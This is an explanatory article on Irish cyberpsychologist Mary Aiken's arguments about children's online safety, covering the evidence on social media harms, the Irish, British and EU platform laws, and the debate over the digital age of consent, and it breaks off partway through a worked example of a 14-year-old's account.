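# Mary Aiken on child online safety, age verification and technology regulation

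## Who is Mary Aiken, and why does she think the internet is unsafe for children?

Mary Aiken is an Irish cyberpsychologist who studies how digital technology affects human behaviour. She specialises in forensic cyberpsychology, the study of criminal, deviant and abnormal behaviour online. Since the 2010s she has pressed the Irish and British governments to regulate online platforms to protect children, through parliamentary evidence, commissioned reports and her bestselling book, *The Cyber Effect* (2016). Much of the evidence in her policy work comes from police, teachers and clinicians, who tend to meet children after something has gone wrong.

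Aiken came to the subject from marketing. In an interview with Rhodes (2021), *Cybersecurity does not protect what it is to be human online*, she recalled working in consumer profiling for an American company in the 1990s, when digital marketing was starting, and finding that her psychology degree had not prepared her to understand it. She resigned, then took a master's in cyberpsychology and a doctorate in forensic cyberpsychology. She is now a professor at the University of East London and chairs the cyberpsychology department at Capitol Technology University in the United States. She is also chief scientist for safety tech (products that protect users from harmful content, contact or conduct online) at Paladin Capital Group, a venture capital firm. Capitol's staff profile, *Dr. Mary Aiken*, lists her as an academic adviser to the European Cybercrime Centre at Europol, the EU's police agency,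 while Paladin's *Mary Aiken, PhD* lists her as a member of Europol's research and development advisory group. Her work also inspired the American television series *CSI: Cyber*, which she helped to produce.

Four terms recur in her proposals. A duty of care is a legal obligation on a platform to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to its users. Age verification means establishing a user's age from reliable evidence, such as an identity document. Age assurance is broader and covers any method of establishing or estimating age, including estimates based on a user's face or behaviour. A recommender system is the algorithm that chooses which content a user sees next.

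### How she thinks harm arises

Aiken set out her case at length on 13 February 2018, before the children's committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. She and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, argued against setting the digital age of consent at 13. The digital age of consent is the age from which children can agree to an online service processing their personal data without a parent's permission. The transcript, the Oireachtas' *Cybersecurity for Children and Young Adults* (2018), covers much more than that dispute.

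O'Sullivan said the internet was designed around a utopian vision in which all users are equal, so it treats children as adults. Aiken made the same complaint about recommender systems. An algorithm that detects an interest in gardening recommends more gardening content. It will also recommend more material on eating disorders or extremism to a child who has started looking at it, because it does not account for the user being a child.

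Aiken placed the formation of identity between the ages of nine and 14, and argued that children on social media spend those years building edited versions of themselves and "crowdsourcing self-esteem" through likes. O'Sullivan gave a hypothetical example of how the algorithm affects that process. A child posts that the cat has died, the platform predicts that few people will engage with the post and shows people other posts instead, and the child concludes that nobody cares. Aiken acknowledged that the underlying science is thin. Psychologists have Jean Piaget's stages of cognitive development for childhood in general, but no equivalent for children's use of technology, so experts have no consensus on when a smartphone becomes suitable for a child. She wanted a group of experts to try to draw up such stages.

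She also asked the committee to think of cyberspace as a place that children go to. EU policy treats the internet as infrastructure, like a railway or a motorway, whereas NATO had recently recognised it as a domain of war alongside land, sea and air. Aiken thought NATO's view was more accurate, and concluded that acts online have consequences offline. For example, a photograph taken on a phone may carry hidden data giving the location, date and time. A predator who extracts the data learns where the child was, that the picture is recent, and perhaps when the child is unsupervised. Teenage sexual curiosity is not new, she said, but earlier generations did not photograph their games and circulate the pictures, and an explicit image of a minor is legally child pornography even when the minor took it.

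Aiken also considers phones habit-forming, and compared a phone to "a giant slot machine". The comparison rests on a well-known finding about learning. If a lever delivers a reward on every press, a person soon stops pressing once the rewards stop. If the reward comes after an unpredictable number of presses, which psychologists call variable-ratio reinforcement, a run of failures looks normal, so the person keeps pressing quickly and for a long time after the rewards have stopped. On Aiken's account, checking a phone works the same way. Only an occasional check brings something welcome, and the uncertainty makes the habit stronger than a steady supply of good messages would.

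She gave this explanation when asked about Snapchat streaks, which count the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages. It fits streaks badly because they are entirely predictable. Children more likely keep them going because they don't want to lose a count that took months to build. "Addictive design" therefore covers at least two different mechanisms, and a rule aimed at one, such as a limit on unpredictable notifications, would not address the other. When the committee asked about brain chemistry, Aiken said that neither witness was a neuroscientist, then mentioned theories about dopamine and added that scientists had not yet proven causation.

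Aiken also says that one harm leads to another. A child who wakes at night to check messages is tired at school, which leads to poor concentration, worse grades and low mood. A teenager who sends an explicit image becomes open to bullying and to sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Bullied children often hide the bullying because they expect their parents to take the phone away. An 11-year-old who hates her body finds a whole community online that encourages her to starve herself, which no one at home or at school does. At a later parliamentary hearing, Mick Moran, who runs Hotline.ie, Ireland's reporting centre for illegal content, credited Aiken with the point that algorithms keep pushing users "to the edge", so that questions about diet eventually lead to anorexic and bulimic content. The Irish Examiner covered the hearing in *Psychologists seeing 'significant increases'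 in young people with eating disorders*.

Finally, Aiken argues that education alone has failed. She told the Oireachtas committee that schools and charities had tried it for 10 or 15 years while the problems got worse. She argued that governments did not rely on lessons alone to deal with smoking or under-age drinking, and that telling children they might fall does not stop them climbing trees. One member objected that a deficiency in education is not the same as its failure. His objection was fair, because problems that worsened while teaching was patchy are little evidence of what good teaching could do. Aiken's later research is more favourable to education than her testimony was, as the survey below shows.

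### The European youth survey

Aiken has helped to test the idea that online harms cluster together. In *European Youth Cybercrime, Online Harm and Online Risk Taking* (2022), Davidson, Aiken and colleagues asked young people what they had done online, whereas most earlier research had treated them as victims. *Intention to Hack?* (2024), by Aiken, Davidson, Walrave and colleagues, draws on the same survey and describes its design. Between June and August 2021, 7,974 people aged 16 to 19 in nine countries completed an anonymous online questionnaire. A research agency recruited them from its existing panels to fill quotas by age, gender and country: about 1,000 each from the UK, France, Spain, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Romania, and about 1,000 from Sweden and Norway combined.

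Some 69% reported at least one of 20 risky, harmful or criminal behaviours in the previous year, 74% of males and 65% of females. Just under half, 47.76%, reported something that could count as a crime. The University of East London published a breakdown:

| Behaviour in the past year | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Tracking or trolling someone | 1 in 4 |
| Sexting | 1 in 5 |
| Money muling (moving criminals' money) | 1 in 8 |
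| Online harassment | 1 in 8 |
| Cyberbullying | 1 in 10 |
| Sextortion | 1 in 13 |

The 69% therefore includes both a 19-year-old who exchanged intimate pictures with a willing partner and a blackmailer. The figures also depend on the question. The university put the hacking rate at one in ten, while *Intention to Hack?* puts it at about one in six among the half of the sample who answered detailed questions about hacking. Most of those who had hacked said they had done it "rarely". The paper's question covered hacking at any time, which may explain some of the gap.

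Eleven of the behaviours, including hacking, fraud, hate speech, cyberbullying and sextortion, were closely correlated. Aiken concluded that police and legislators should stop handling each one separately. That seems reasonable, but the correlation is weaker support for the idea that one harm leads to another, since a general taste for breaking rules would produce the same cluster. In the hacking analysis, Aiken and colleagues found that offline delinquency predicted hacking, whereas "toxic disinhibition", the tendency to behave worse online than in person, had no significant direct link with it. They interpreted their results as suggesting that online and offline crime are not sharply divided. This fits poorly with an account of cyberspace as a separate place that changes how people behave. They also found that the strongest predictor of young people's intention to hack was what they believed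 their parents would think of hacking, and they recommended educating parents.

The survey has limits that matter for child protection in particular, starting with the fact that it included nobody under 16. Respondents were questioned only once, so the results cannot show what came first. They were also members of commercial panels, which is why the authors suggested repeating the work on a random sample.

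### Does social media cause the harm?

In 2018 Aiken told the committee that rates of anxiety and depression in young people had risen by 70% in 25 years, that 17% of Irish 17- and 18-year-olds admitted to self-harm, and that one in five young people woke in the night to check messages. Later in the session she said that researchers lacked the long-term studies needed to prove causation, and then that it "does not take a rocket scientist" to see that pornography damages an eight-year-old. Her admission about causation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the statistics she cited cannot show that the internet is harming young people.

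The 70% figure describes a trend over the 25 years before 2018, so it starts in 1993, long before any child had a social media account. Hagell (2009), in *Time trends in adolescent well-being*, summarised British surveys in which parents answered comparable questions about their teenagers. Emotional problems rose from the mid-1980s to 1999 and then stopped rising. Instagram did not exist then, so it cannot have caused that rise. Between 1999 and 2004 the average score that parents gave barely moved, from 1.93 to 1.92, and teenagers' ratings of themselves improved, although teachers' ratings got worse. Hagell's data end in 2004, however, and later evidence fits Aiken's argument better. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Striking increase in mental health conditions in children and young people*, surveys of symptoms showed no consistent long-term increase, but there were early signs of worsening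 among young adults between 2011 and 2014, when smartphones were spreading. The self-harm figure covers a single year, so it cannot show a rise on its own.

Sleep is one of Aiken's more plausible examples, because a buzzing phone can wake a child at night. According to Aiken, children who check messages at night are three times more likely to feel constantly tired at school. But an anxious child who can't sleep will also reach for a phone, which would produce the same statistic. To find out whether phones are causing the tiredness, researchers would have to remove them from some bedrooms, chosen at random, and see whether those children slept better.

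The evidence on cyberbullying also leaves cause and effect unclear. Aiken listed depression, anxiety and self-harm among its consequences, and NHS Digital figures for 11- to 19-year-olds in England in 2017 show a strong link. Among girls with a mental disorder, 46.5% had been bullied online in the past year, against 21.7% of girls without one, and the gap among boys was similar. Bullying may have made some of these children ill, but bullies also pick on children who are already struggling, and data from a single point in time can't show how much of the gap each explains. Aiken's statement that four of the five leading platforms worsen anxiety rests on a survey by the Royal Society for Public Health. According to CEOP Education's *#statusOfMind*, the society asked 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 how they felt each platform affected them. Their opinions are useful, but they don't establish that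 the platforms worsened their anxiety.

Research since then has not closed the gap. In 2021 Aiken told Rhodes that her team's review for Ofcom, the British regulator, had found no consensus on risks and harms, difficulty separating correlation from causation, and large differences between individuals. The team decided that ranking harms by size was not feasible. In *Understanding adolescent criminal and risky online sexual behaviors*, Davidson, Aiken and colleagues (2024) reported that the more often young people sexted, shared indecent images or watched pornography, the higher their depression, anxiety and stress. This pattern could mean that the behaviours cause distress, or that the unhappiest teenagers take the most risks.

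Candice Odgers, an American developmental psychologist, thinks the second reading is nearer the truth. In *Kids and social media*, Masnick gives a sympathetic account of her 2026 TED talk. By that account, she holds that the data show no significant effect on boys, and that causation runs the other way among girls, with those who are already unwell and lack support going online more. Her alternative explanation for the rise in youth suicide risk in the United States since 2008 is that adults were in distress first. Adult suicide had been rising since 1999, and drug overdoses among parents more than doubled between 2011 and 2021.

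Odgers argues persuasively that causation could run the other way, from distress to social media use. Her alternative explanation, the American drug epidemic, is less convincing. A correlation with overdoses is no more proof of cause than a correlation with Instagram use, and an American epidemic is unlikely to explain distress in Dublin or Glasgow. She and Aiken also disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. Odgers says that adults "broke the internet", and she objects to removing children from it.

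The strength of the evidence for Aiken's case depends on the harm. Her case is strong on blackmail, because when someone threatens to publish a child's photograph, the cause of the child's distress is clear. She told the Oireachtas committee in 2018 that her group at Europol had noted victims as young as seven. Her case is fairly strong on recommender systems that show starvation content to a child who is already ill, where the worry is that the content will make the illness worse. The broader claim that ordinary social media use has made a generation anxious remains contested, and the associations in Aiken's own studies cannot settle it.

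Aiken replied in 2018 that legislators should not wait. By the time researchers had enough evidence to show the damage, she said, governments would be trying to undo the harm to a whole generation. Her argument is about who should carry the risk while the science is unsettled, and it does not depend on the 70% figure. It does assume that acting early does children little harm. Odgers disputes this because she expects bans to push teenagers into less regulated spaces and cut some of them off from their friends.

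## What legal duties does she want platforms to have?

Aiken wants a statutory regulator to hold platforms accountable for the whole range of online harms, from bullying and grooming to compulsive use. This would replace self-regulation, under which platforms set and enforce their own safety rules. She made this case to the Oireachtas justice committee on 16 October 2019. The transcript, the Oireachtas' *Online Harassment and Harmful Communications* (2019), also records objections from two lawyers. Ronan Lupton is a barrister who also represents the telecommunications industry, though he told the committee he was not speaking for it. T.J. McIntyre chaired the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. Both agreed with Aiken that the Oireachtas should legislate but disagreed with her about what the law should say.

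### The 2019 proposal

Aiken objected to self-regulation on the grounds that platforms profit from harm. Extreme content holds children's attention, which advertisers pay for, so companies have little reason to remove it. She compared the industry to tobacco and opioid companies, which had ignored evidence and blamed their victims. She also blamed the state for failing to act on two reports: a 2014 report by a government advisory group on which she and Lupton had served, and the Law Reform Commission's 2016 report on harmful communications, on which she had advised. Lupton agreed with her about both reports.

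She wanted the law to address all the harms together because one case often involves several. Her example was a boy who had sexually exploited two younger cousins and threatened to circulate recordings of one of them if she refused further contact. The High Court judge had expressed concern about the number of children committing serious offences after seeing pornography on their phones. Aiken concluded that a law on intimate images would fail if it ignored children's access to pornography. The case shows abuse and blackmail occurring together, but a single prosecution can't establish whether pornography caused either.

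Aiken's model was the British government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019, which covered child abuse, harassment, self-harm material and "designed addiction" in one scheme. The White Paper's central proposal was a statutory duty of care. At the hearing, Aiken asked for a framework that would make clear the industry's responsibility to protect Irish users, but she did not use the phrase "duty of care". Lupton was the witness who discussed duties of care. In the March 2026 article *Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment has arrived*, Aiken wrote that companies owe children "a meaningful duty of care".

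The University of Essex's *Tackling online harms* credits Lorna Woods, a law professor there, and her colleagues with the framework behind the British legislation. Aiken's own advice to the British government was mostly about technology and evidence. She told Rhodes in 2021 that she and Julia Davidson, a criminologist, had worked with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on a 2020 study of the safety tech industry. Ofcom then commissioned their team to review harms to minors, to help it write guidance for video-sharing platforms. She was also advising the Online Safety Data Initiative, which aimed to give companies data for building tools to detect harmful content.

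She asked for an independent statutory body to oversee platforms in Ireland, but said little about the rules it should enforce. Her most specific suggestion was that legislators consider capping the number of online connections a teenager can have. She based it on Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 relationships before social stress sets in. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived that figure by comparing brain size with group size in primates. It is a poor guide to how many app contacts would harm a 14-year-old, who may never speak to most of them.

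### The lawyers' objections

McIntyre was worried about a scheme that the Law Reform Commission had proposed and the government had largely adopted. Platforms would have to follow codes of practice that prohibited harmful content. Anyone could ask a platform to remove a post and, if it refused, appeal to a digital safety commissioner. But the commission had only given examples of harmful content and had not defined it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state can restrict speech only through a law clear enough for people to predict what it covers. McIntyre argued that the scheme would fail that test, because first the platform and then the commissioner would have to make a subjective judgment. He added that courts in the United States and Canada had struck down bullying offences for vagueness.

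McIntyre also objected that the scheme was unfair to the person whose post came down, because it did not guarantee them notice, a chance to respond or an appeal to a court. He was willing to accept a commissioner who applied clearly defined rules and heard both sides, as a cheaper alternative to the courts for, say, someone defamed by a post. For speech that was legal but "toxic, nasty and unpleasant", he preferred pressure on advertisers.

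Aiken answered that the committee was dealing with human behaviour as well as points of law. She said that people are less inhibited online, citing the psychologist John Suler, and that lesser offences escalate if nobody punishes them. She asked the politicians whether the abuse they received had grown. It may well have, but a rise in total abuse doesn't show that the same people progress from insults to threats. Her later European survey questioned respondents only once, so it can't show that either. Even if offences do escalate, McIntyre's problem remains, because legislators who want to stop abuse early must still say which early acts they are prohibiting.

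She had a better answer on who needs protection. Jim O'Callaghan, a member of the committee, asked why somebody should not be free to abuse him online. Aiken replied that he was an adult and a public figure, "robust and resilient", and that a child, an elderly person or someone with a mental illness would find the same environment much harsher. Her answer supports stricter rules on what platforms show to children much more than it supports rules on what adults say to one another.

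Aiken favoured some legislation on online bullying, mainly as a deterrent, but she did not want many teenagers taken to court. She proposed that the state treat young offenders as Europol and Britain's National Crime Agency were then treating young hackers, who had committed a crime but were steered into programmes that taught them to stop. McIntyre also wanted to keep children out of the criminal justice system, but he thought adding offences was an odd way to do it.

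McIntyre's most practical objection was that the Garda, the Irish police, did not enforce existing laws. In 2012 a Donegal teenager, Erin Gallagher, died by suicide after online bullying, and McIntyre said gardaí had told her it was a civil matter. In 2019 they said the same to a family who had suffered racist abuse after appearing in a supermarket advertisement, and opened an investigation only after the case drew publicity. The national cybercrime bureau had about 30 staff, and its head had said the force needed 120. McIntyre warned that any new offences risked going unenforced too (The Journal, *Govt making 'little or no progress' against online abuse and child exploitation*, 2019).

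Aiken agreed about resources but thought that even 120 people would be too few. The largest social media company in Ireland had about 2.5 million users. If one in a thousand reported harassment after a weekend, 2,500 people would turn up at Garda stations on Monday morning. She wanted software to collect the evidence and assemble case files, and acknowledged that this "brings us into the area of surveillance". Her arithmetic is a stronger argument for putting duties on platforms than for automating prosecutions, because a platform that changes its algorithm can prevent thousands of incidents without anyone having to investigate each one. *A duty of care in Australia's Online Safety Act* (2024), a briefing by the policy research group Reset.Tech Australia, makes a similar case and compares removing individual posts to whack-a-mole.

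Lupton's main concern was the legal status of platforms. Under the EU's electronic commerce directive of 2000, a company that hosts other people's posts is not liable for an illegal post until it learns of the post, and must then act. A publisher has no such protection. Lupton warned that an Irish law declaring hosts to be publishers would conflict with EU law, which overrides national law, and could seriously damage online commerce and conversation. EU law also forbids member states to make platforms monitor everything their users post. Lupton said member states can still impose duties of care, but it is difficult to decide where a duty of care turns into monitoring.

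Aiken replied that legislators should decide whether platforms are publishers or broadcasters, instead of letting companies define themselves. She asked the committee to imagine the national broadcaster, RTÉ, leaving its studio door open and broadcasting whoever walked in. The comparison works for posts that a recommender system has selected, but not for private messages or unread posts, which nobody has chosen to broadcast. She pointed out that EU law was under constant review. When Senator Martin Conway urged Ireland to seek a European solution, she supported one but refused to wait for it.

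### The 2022 hearing and abuse of politicians

When Aiken appeared before the Oireachtas media committee on 2 February 2022 to discuss disinformation, the government had already published its Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill, which did not mention the subject. In her opening statement (Oireachtas, 2022), she recommended an Irish taxonomy of online harms, research on the Irish safety tech industry, a framework combining media literacy with technology, and an advisory committee on disinformation. She predicted that regulation would fail without them.

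The taxonomy would have partly supplied the definitions McIntyre wanted. It is also in tension with the Ofcom review, which had ruled out "a hierarchy or taxonomy of harms", a phrase Aiken quoted to Rhodes. The two positions are compatible if the Irish taxonomy would sort harms into kinds without ranking them, as the review did when it classed disinformation under manipulation.

Aiken told the committee that Irish regulation would affect the rest of the world because so many internet companies have their headquarters in Ireland, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ireland urged to seize 'seatbelt moment' and regulate against online harm*. The newspaper attributed the phrase "seatbelt moment", meaning the point at which education is no longer enough and the law has to require protection, as it did for cars, to "experts", not to Aiken by name. McIntyre had told the 2019 hearing that it was misleading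 to say the headquarters gave Ireland an outsized role, but he made exceptions for data protection and video-sharing platforms. The second exception is large because it includes TikTok and YouTube.

Aiken also proposed that the Oireachtas consider a specific offence of abusing public figures online. In *Targeting public figures online 'should be a hate crime'*, McCurry reported that Aiken justified the proposal by calling trolling a form of "everyday sadism" and saying that young people who see politicians and their families under attack will not want to enter politics.

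In 2019 she had said that a politician needed less protection than a child, citing his resilience. She could reply that the new offence would protect public life, since one politician's resilience doesn't help people who are deterred from standing for office. But that is a different justification, and it leads to a law about political speech, where the case for restriction is weakest. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1986 that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private citizens.

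Irish law had also changed between the two hearings. The Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 made it a crime to send even one threatening or grossly offensive message with intent to cause harm, and it protects politicians like anyone else. A new offence would mostly have extended the law to milder abuse, which is hard to separate from harsh criticism.

At the same session, Aiken recognised that legislators had to balance free expression against censorship. She complained of a "cyber pitchfork mob" that gets people thrown off platforms without due process or a fair hearing, and blamed this on a lack of legislation. McIntyre had raised much the same concern in 2019 about takedowns under a proposal for legislation.

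### What the three laws require

The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, and Ireland passed the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act that December. Britain, which Aiken had expected to be first, passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023. Each law lets public authorities investigate and fine platforms, which was her central demand in 2019.

| Law | Who enforces it | Main duties | Largest fine |
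|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 (UK) | Ofcom | Assess and reduce the risks from illegal content, and from content harmful to children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 (Ireland) | Coimisiún na Meán, the media and online safety regulator | Follow binding safety codes | €20 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher |
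| Digital Services Act (EU) | European Commission and national regulators | Act on reports of illegal content and protect minors; the largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks to society | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Ireland addressed the problem of definition by listing the kinds of content that count as harmful. According to the minister's written answer in the Oireachtas' *Social Media* (2022), these include material connected with 42 existing criminal offences. They also include serious cyberbullying and material that promotes eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, but content in this second group counts only if it creates a risk to life, or a reasonably foreseeable risk of significant harm to someone's physical or mental health. The list of offences provides the predictability McIntyre asked for. The health test still requires judgment, but over a much narrower range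 of content than the Law Reform Commission had left open.

The British Act treats adults and children differently. Ministers had planned to make the largest platforms address content that was legal but harmful to adults. In *The internet isn't a playground*, written while the Bill was pending, the family-safety organisation Parent Zone predicted that they would retreat from this plan but keep the duty of care, which they did. For children, the Act names pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and a second tier that includes bullying and violent content. Parliament ended up close to what Aiken told O'Callaghan in 2019, leaving adults to cope with legal abuse and making platforms responsible for shielding children from it.

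The legal-certainty objection is still partly valid. The British Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm, and in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce 'psychological harm' online*, Professor Osman (2025) points out that such laws usually leave psychological harm undefined. Given this uncertainty, a platform facing a large fine may remove lawful posts. It could also argue that distress falls short of harm and do nothing.

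The fair procedures McIntyre wanted are now largely law. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give the user reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also offer an internal appeal, and users can take the dispute to an independent body or a court. The British Act requires platforms to run complaints procedures and to have regard to freedom of expression. Ofcom supervises their systems but does not rule on individual posts.

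Lupton's position prevailed too. The EU law still exempts hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, and it keeps the ban on general monitoring. It also adds duties to manage risk, so Aiken got much of the accountability she wanted without the change of legal status.

### Enforcement, and her view of the results

Aiken thought the Irish Act was achieving little when she discussed it on RTÉ, the national broadcaster, in April 2024. *Child protection on social media with Professor Mary Aiken on Drivetime* describes an investigation in which a reporter opened accounts as a 13-year-old and received self-harm content within 40 minutes. The interviewer objected that no real child had been involved, and Aiken replied that this made no difference. She was right on the narrow point, because the investigation tested what the platform would show to an account registered as a child's,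 but it can't show how often real children see such material.

When he said that the government had already legislated, she replied that the law was not yet stopping children from seeing damaging content. It could hardly have done so by then, because Coimisiún na Meán did not adopt its Online Safety Code, the binding rules for video-sharing platforms based in Ireland, until October 2024, and many of the detailed duties began only in July 2025. Her complaint about delay is stronger, because the EU's Court of Justice had fined Ireland €2.5 million in February 2024 over the directive on audiovisual media, which the 2022 Act was meant to implement. She attributed the fine to missing protections for children, but Ireland had been late in writing the whole directive into its law, and the directive also covers broadcasting and video on demand.

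In July 2025, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Code from X, which had argued that the Code went beyond the directive and conflicted with the Digital Services Act. That November, Coimisiún na Meán opened an investigation into whether X lets users appeal when it refuses to remove content they have reported. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges and transparency failures, none of which concerned children directly. The Irish Times (2026) reported in February that the Commission was also investigating Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

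In Britain the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety that July. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, argues that the regime "is not working as intended". It wants the government to amend the Act quickly and then bring in a new one that builds on it, with a duty of care under which platforms are judged by outcomes. In a Commons debate in March 2026, an MP also called for a stronger Act and for Ofcom to have the power to enforce it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government has since announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which goes well beyond a duty to reduce risk.

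None of these laws resolves McIntyre's complaint about policing. They give regulators power over companies, but a victim who wants a blackmailer found and prosecuted still depends on the Garda having enough investigators.

Aiken's emphasis has moved from content towards design. In her March 2026 article, she welcomed a California jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. *The big issue*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, put the damages at $6 million. Meta pointed to difficult home lives and personal vulnerabilities, and both companies said they would appeal. Aiken read the verdict as a sign that courts now accept that harm can be built into a product, and urged the Irish government to regulate without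 waiting for American juries.

A duty about design avoids some free speech problems, because a regulator that restricts endless scrolling for children does not have to decide which posts are harmful. The regulator does need evidence about which features cause harm, and a verdict on one woman's experience is weak evidence. The Digital Services Act already covers some design features. In 2024 the Commission opened investigations into whether TikTok and Meta design their services in ways that encourage addiction in children. Its non-binding guidelines of July 2025 recommend switching off streaks, autoplay and push notifications for children by default. Coimisiún na Meán left recommender systems out of its own Code because it considered them covered by the EU law, so the Irish rules that Aiken spent years demanding do not directly control the algorithms she considers most dangerous to children.

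## At what age should children be allowed on social media?

Aiken has treated 16 as an important threshold since 2018, but her view of which rules should apply to younger children has changed. In 2018 she wanted parents to decide whether a platform could profile a child under 16, which means using personal data to infer the child's interests or traits. In 2026 she and Julia Davidson proposed keeping under-13s off social media and giving 13- to 15-year-olds a restricted version of it. Neither position goes as far as the ban for under-16s that Australia has introduced and the British government plans.

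### The fight over the digital age of consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires a company to have one of six legal grounds, such as the user's consent, for processing personal data. Article 8 applies only when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, rather than on another ground such as needing the data to fulfil its contract with the user. Children can give that consent themselves from the age of 16, though member states may lower the threshold to as low as 13. Below the threshold, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the company must make "reasonable efforts" to check that a parent did.

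The Irish government set the age at 13, which Aiken and O'Sullivan opposed at the February 2018 hearing. According to the Oireachtas transcript, O'Sullivan began by saying that children of any age could still browse Wikipedia or do their homework online, because the rule did not cover activities that involve no profiling. The government had defended 13 partly by citing a child's right to participate online under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. O'Sullivan replied that the convention predates social media and contains no such right.

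They also argued that a 13-year-old can't judge what she is agreeing to. Aiken said the data she shares could include home and school addresses, location, phone numbers and private messages, and could expose her whole family. Irish law was more cautious in other areas. O'Sullivan said a 13-year-old could not buy a dog licence, and Aiken cited a 2011 Law Reform Commission report on medical treatment, which recommended against presuming that under-16s can consent. The medical comparison supports her case less than she suggested, because the commission also proposed a "mature minor" test, under which a younger child who understands the decision may be able to make it. Article 8 has no such test, so a parent can overrule even a very mature 15-year-old.

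Aiken preferred to leave the assessment to parents, who know their own child. She also valued the conversation the rule would force. A child who has to ask permission to join Instagram tells her parents what she is doing online, and with a threshold of 13 rather than 16, children would stop having to ask three years earlier. O'Sullivan saw no disadvantage for the child, since a willing parent can say yes. Aiken conceded that there was "no developmental reason" for choosing 13 or 16, but thought the law should err towards the older age because children mature at different rates. She said Germany, France and the Netherlands had chosen 16, although France settled on 15 that summer.

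O'Sullivan was wrong that a higher age has no downside. Some children have hostile or absent parents, and the GDPR's exception to parental consent covers counselling services but not the platforms where an isolated teenager finds friends. Aiken and O'Sullivan also insisted that the rule was not about access, yet much of their evidence concerned sextortion, lost sleep and eating-disorder sites. Parental consent could prevent those harms only if parents used it to refuse an account, which would make the rule one about access.

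Ireland's main children's organisations wanted the digital age of consent set at 13. Niall Muldoon, the Ombudsman for Children, called the age of consent "something of a red herring", because protecting a child's data is different from protecting the child. The Journal's *Children's rights groups angry at Dáil vote setting digital age of consent* reports that the Irish Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (ISPCC), the Children's Rights Alliance and two other charities agreed with him. They also thought that an age of 16 would be unenforceable and would relieve companies of responsibility for the children using their services. A company that officially bars under-16s can design its service for adults and disregard the 14-year-olds who use it anyway. WhatsApp's decision that spring to raise its minimum age in the EU from 13 to 16, which it reversed in 2024, gave their argument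 some support. Tanya Ward of the Children's Rights Alliance warned that companies might withdraw some services from children, according to Irish Legal News' *Justice committee votes down proposal to set digital age of consent*.

The justice committee rejected an amendment to set the age at 16, to the charities' relief. In May 2018 the full Dáil, the lower house, reversed that decision, voting 56 to 51 for an amendment from Labour and Fianna Fáil despite government opposition. Sean Sherlock, a Labour member who had questioned Aiken and O'Sullivan in February, made much the same case as they had. He asked whether a 13-year-old has the capacity to enter a contract, and stressed that the rule did not decide when children could go online.

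The change probably did little for children's safety. A child could get around the consent requirement by typing a false date of birth, and the justice minister predicted that "tech-savvy" teenagers would get around it, in a written answer published in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2018). Companies could avoid it too. When the GDPR took effect, Meta switched from consent to its contract with users as the legal basis for most of its processing of Facebook and Instagram users' data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not announce until January 2023 that a contract could not justify personalised advertising. Aiken and O'Sullivan had told the committee that reliable age verification was critical, but the Dáil passed the age limit without it.

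### What Aiken and Davidson propose now

In *Beyond the ban*, Aiken and Davidson (2026) proposed three tiers. Children under 13 would have no social media accounts. Most platforms already set 13 as their minimum age, but many younger children use them anyway, so the change would be to enforce that limit.

From 13 to 15, teenagers would get Teen Mode. They could communicate and take part, but the platform would limit profiling, targeted advertising and highly personalised recommendations. It would restrict algorithmic feeds by default and curb endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks. It would do more to keep out self-harm material, violence, extremism and eating-disorder communities. From 16, users could have fuller access, though the platform would still have safety and transparency duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. Aiken and Davidson want policymakers to consider games too, since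 many now have messaging, livestreams and recommendation algorithms.

In 2018 Aiken told the committee that she did not favour "a prescriptive ban", but she was talking about smartphones, so she hasn't simply reversed herself. She wanted expert guidelines that parents could point to when a seven-year-old demanded a phone. She compared them to the law on alcohol, which stops a 17-year-old from buying a beer but lets his father give him one at home. The 2026 proposal leaves out that parental discretion. Under-13s could not have accounts even with their parents' consent, and platforms, rather than parents, would limit what 14-year-olds see. One likely reason is that Britain now has a regulator that can give orders to social media platforms, which neither Britain nor Ireland had in 2018.

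The idea of Teen Mode had already come up at the 2018 hearing. O'Sullivan used Aiken's line that the internet has "no shallow end" and complained that nobody offered a light version of Snapchat. Aiken asked why young children could not have devices that connected only to a safe part of the internet.

The age boundaries still need better support. Aiken and Davidson say their tiers follow developmental stages, and that by 16 teenagers generally have more self-control. That is surely true on average, but 15-year-olds also generally have more self-control than 14-year-olds. Aiken and Davidson cite no study that supports setting the boundaries at 13 and 16 in particular.

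A bigger gap is that their list of restrictions omits messages from strangers, which can lead to grooming and sextortion. Teen Mode mostly addresses compulsive use and harmful recommendations. The phrase "by default" also leaves unclear whether a 14-year-old could turn the algorithmic feed back on.

### One 14-year-old under four sets of rules

If the digital age of consent is 13, a 14-year-old in Cork can open an Instagram account and agree to being profiled without her parents knowing. The algorithm then learns from everything she looks at.

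If the digital age of consent is 16, Instagram needs a parent's agreement for any processing of a younger girl's data that relies on consent. If her mother agrees, the girl gets the same feed as before, because parental permission doesn't change the algorithm. If her mother refuses, the girl can go without Instagram or claim to be 16.

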